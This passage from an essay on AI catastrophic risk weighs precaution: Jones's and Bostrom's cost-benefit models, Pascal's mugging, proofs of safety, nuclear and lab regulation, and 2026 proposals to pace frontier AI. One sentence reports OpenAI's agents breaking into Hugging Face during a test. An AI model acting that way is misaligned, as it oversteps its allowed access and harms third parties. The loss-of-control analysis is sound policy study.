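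Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. As an approximate test, spending is worthwhile in his model only if the product of three numbers is above 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's income would eliminate (0.5), the number of years (10), and the value of the lives at stake as a fraction of a year's income (0.6). Here the product is 3. If money were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

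The huge figure therefore depends on how much safety spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. There is also probably not enough useful safety work to spend a sixth of the American economy on. The more modest conclusion, that current spending is probably too low, needs much weaker assumptions.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms leads to a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger threatens to kill a trillion trillion people by magic unless the victim hands over a wallet. However small a probability the victim assigns to the threat, the mugger can name a death toll large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. If precaution works the same way, anyone could block any activity by claiming that it might cause a large enough catastrophe.

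Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This will convince only people who give those estimates some weight, and Narayanan and Kapoor give them none. But a sceptic who rejects the $1 trillion measure only because the risk is low has to be fairly sure that the risk is below about 1 in 1,600, which also requires evidence.

Much of the problem comes from counting people who do not yet exist. At $2 million a life, the deaths of all 8 billion people alive today would be a loss of $16,000 trillion, so a $1 trillion measure against extinction must lower the risk by at least 1 in 16,000 to be worth its cost. If only present people count, that threshold cannot fall any lower, however terrible the predicted catastrophe. If the calculation includes MacAskill's 80 trillion possible future people at the same value, a reduction of 1 in 160 million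 is enough, and nobody can tell whether a policy raises or lowers the risk by so small an amount. Governments that want to guard against Pascal's mugging can base their decisions on people alive now, and by Jones's calculation they would still have reason to act.

### The dangers of precaution

Sunstein objects in *Paralyzing Principle* that risks lie "on all sides of social situations", so a government that tried to avoid every risk could neither act nor refrain from acting. For example, Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 while it was still burning coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mostly through air pollution.

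*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who is also likely to die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligent system might cure. Bostrom calculates that if people have 40 years left on average, and successful AI medicine would extend that to 1,400, launching the system immediately raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

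These thresholds show when average life expectancy rises, which is different from the risk people would accept. At a risk of 96%, life expectancy in the model rises from 40 years to 56, yet nearly everyone would refuse that risk. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. The calculation also leaves out future generations, which Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. Once Bostrom allows for safety research to reduce the risk over time, the best choice in his model is often to wait, usually for less than ten years. For many inputs, he would have developers move quickly until they have a highly capable system and then pause briefly before using it fully.

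How much risk is acceptable also depends on what people want from AI. In a related presentation, Jones (2025) considers AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. People with little aversion to risk would accept a 33% chance. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, because extra consumption adds little to their already comfortable lives. But if the same AI also halved death rates, even quite cautious people would accept about 25%. Most of the case for hurrying is therefore about medicine, and a government could speed up medical uses of AI without hurrying everything else.

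Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Enforcement could require a powerful control apparatus that outlives its purpose. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be sudden and more dangerous than steady development. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to accept a later one.

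All of these are plausible, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, so they are as uncertain as the dangers of AI. Some are reasons to design a pause better. For instance, the risk that a rival takes the lead is a strong objection to one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that includes the rival. A temporary pause is also easier to reverse than a catastrophe. In 1974, biologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the experiments under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, and regulators relaxed the rules as experience accumulated.

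### Attention to present harms

In 2023, the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. Price answers that societies can care about both, and that decisions made now may restrict what people can do later. He concedes that time and money are limited, so some competition is unavoidable. A grant for research on deceptive AI systems does nothing for someone denied a loan by a faulty algorithm. Other work, such as incident reporting, outside audits and laws that make companies responsible for what their systems do, helps with both problems. Price's principle doesn't justify neglecting ordinary harms, since harm that is certain to affect many people can have a larger expected toll than an unlikely catastrophe.

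### What precaution asks of research

Versions of the precautionary principle differ in what they require. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 drew up a stronger version, which places the burden of proof on the people proposing an activity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because the science is unsettled, the threat of extinction from AI could in theory require precautionary regulation under international law. Opponents of such regulation cite the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

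Price defends an unequal burden of proof by comparing emergency rooms with courts. Doctors treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks because missing a real one can kill the patient, and courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. In the same way, people who want to set aside a possible catastrophe should need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it.

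It is hard to decide how strong the evidence must be. Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. But nobody can demonstrate a failure rate that low for a complex AI system before using it. Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem with much simpler software. Requiring developers to prove such a rate would therefore amount to a ban. A more workable rule would require them to study a system before deployment and pass tests, with stricter tests for systems that could do more harm.

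Those tests need pass marks fixed in advance, or a company could decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the results and the sales forecasts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety plans of 12 companies against 65 criteria based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new scientific knowledge. However, the scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

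Researchers can also work on detection and recovery, which are useful whatever the probability is. Influenza was the top pandemic threat on Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain had not planned for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues therefore start from the capabilities a government needs. They wrote varied scenarios for loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, and judged which capabilities would help in each.

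They then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules, including one that considers only the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. That rule favoured the power to contain AI systems already in use. If this result holds up, governments could begin preparing before they agree on the probabilities or on how cautious to be. The pilot is small, and only 13 of the 65 capabilities were rated, each by at most two people.

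### Reactors and dangerous pathogens

Regulators of nuclear reactors and disease laboratories already apply most of these ideas. The table compares American practice in both fields with the situation for the most advanced AI models.

| | Nuclear reactors | Dangerous pathogens | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | The regulator must license the plant | Laboratories must register to hold listed pathogens | Developers mostly run their own tests |
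| Limits set in advance | Operators must shut down if key safety equipment stays broken too long | The pathogen and the work determine the level of containment | Companies set their own, often vaguely |
| Independent checks | Government inspectors work at every plant | Government inspectors visit laboratories | Mostly by agreement with the developer |
| Recovery | Plants and local authorities rehearse emergencies | Laboratories need plans for leaks and infections | Few rehearsed plans |

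Reactor regulators can use probabilities because they have decades of data on pumps and valves. The NRC's guideline is that core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Biologists have no comparable figure for most laboratory accidents. They choose the level of containment based on how severe the disease is, how it spreads and whether a treatment exists, so a laboratory can take strict precautions without an estimate of the chance of a pandemic.

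AI companies' thresholds resemble the biologists' approach because they depend mainly on what a model can do. But developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, whereas a laboratory usually knows which viruses it stores. Rules that apply only from release would therefore miss some of the danger. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### The policy dispute in late 2026

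The European Union has gone furthest in turning these ideas into duties. Companies can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to model how their most capable systems could cause large-scale harm and to decide beforehand what level of risk is acceptable. Signatories must write down their reasoning, which regulators can then challenge. But current risk models omit any scenario that nobody thought of, so a company could follow the code and still overlook the main danger.

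California's SB 53 lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety plan. The fine is small for these companies, and tying it to promises they write themselves gives them a reason to promise little.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing such research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but the request does not commit their employers to anything. It comes close to meeting Gardiner's condition about gains, because developing the means to slow down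 sacrifices little compared with slowing down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and that would let governments block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

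About 15 million people die in 90 days. If such a wait delayed medical advances that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, about 150,000 more people would die. It would save more lives than that, on average, if it cut the probability of a catastrophe killing 800 million people by more than about 1 in 5,200. Repeated waits would add to the deaths from delay, and they would achieve little unless evaluators used the time to find and fix problems.

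David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork that might ruin a small competitor. But a rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce the risk. Legislators could deal with much of the problem by exempting small developers and not letting the companies write the tests.

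OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This position is close to maximin, since they would give up any gain to avoid surrendering control. Their proposal is less absolute, because the limits would rise as safeguards improved.

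They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expects that limits on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour and can make them more capable without improving their predictions of text. Kaplan nonetheless published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

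A limit is only as reliable as the measurements used to check it, and measurement may be the hardest part of any agreement. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown might be harder to agree on than nuclear arms control was during the Cold War. The treaties of that period limited missiles and bombers, which each side could count from satellites.
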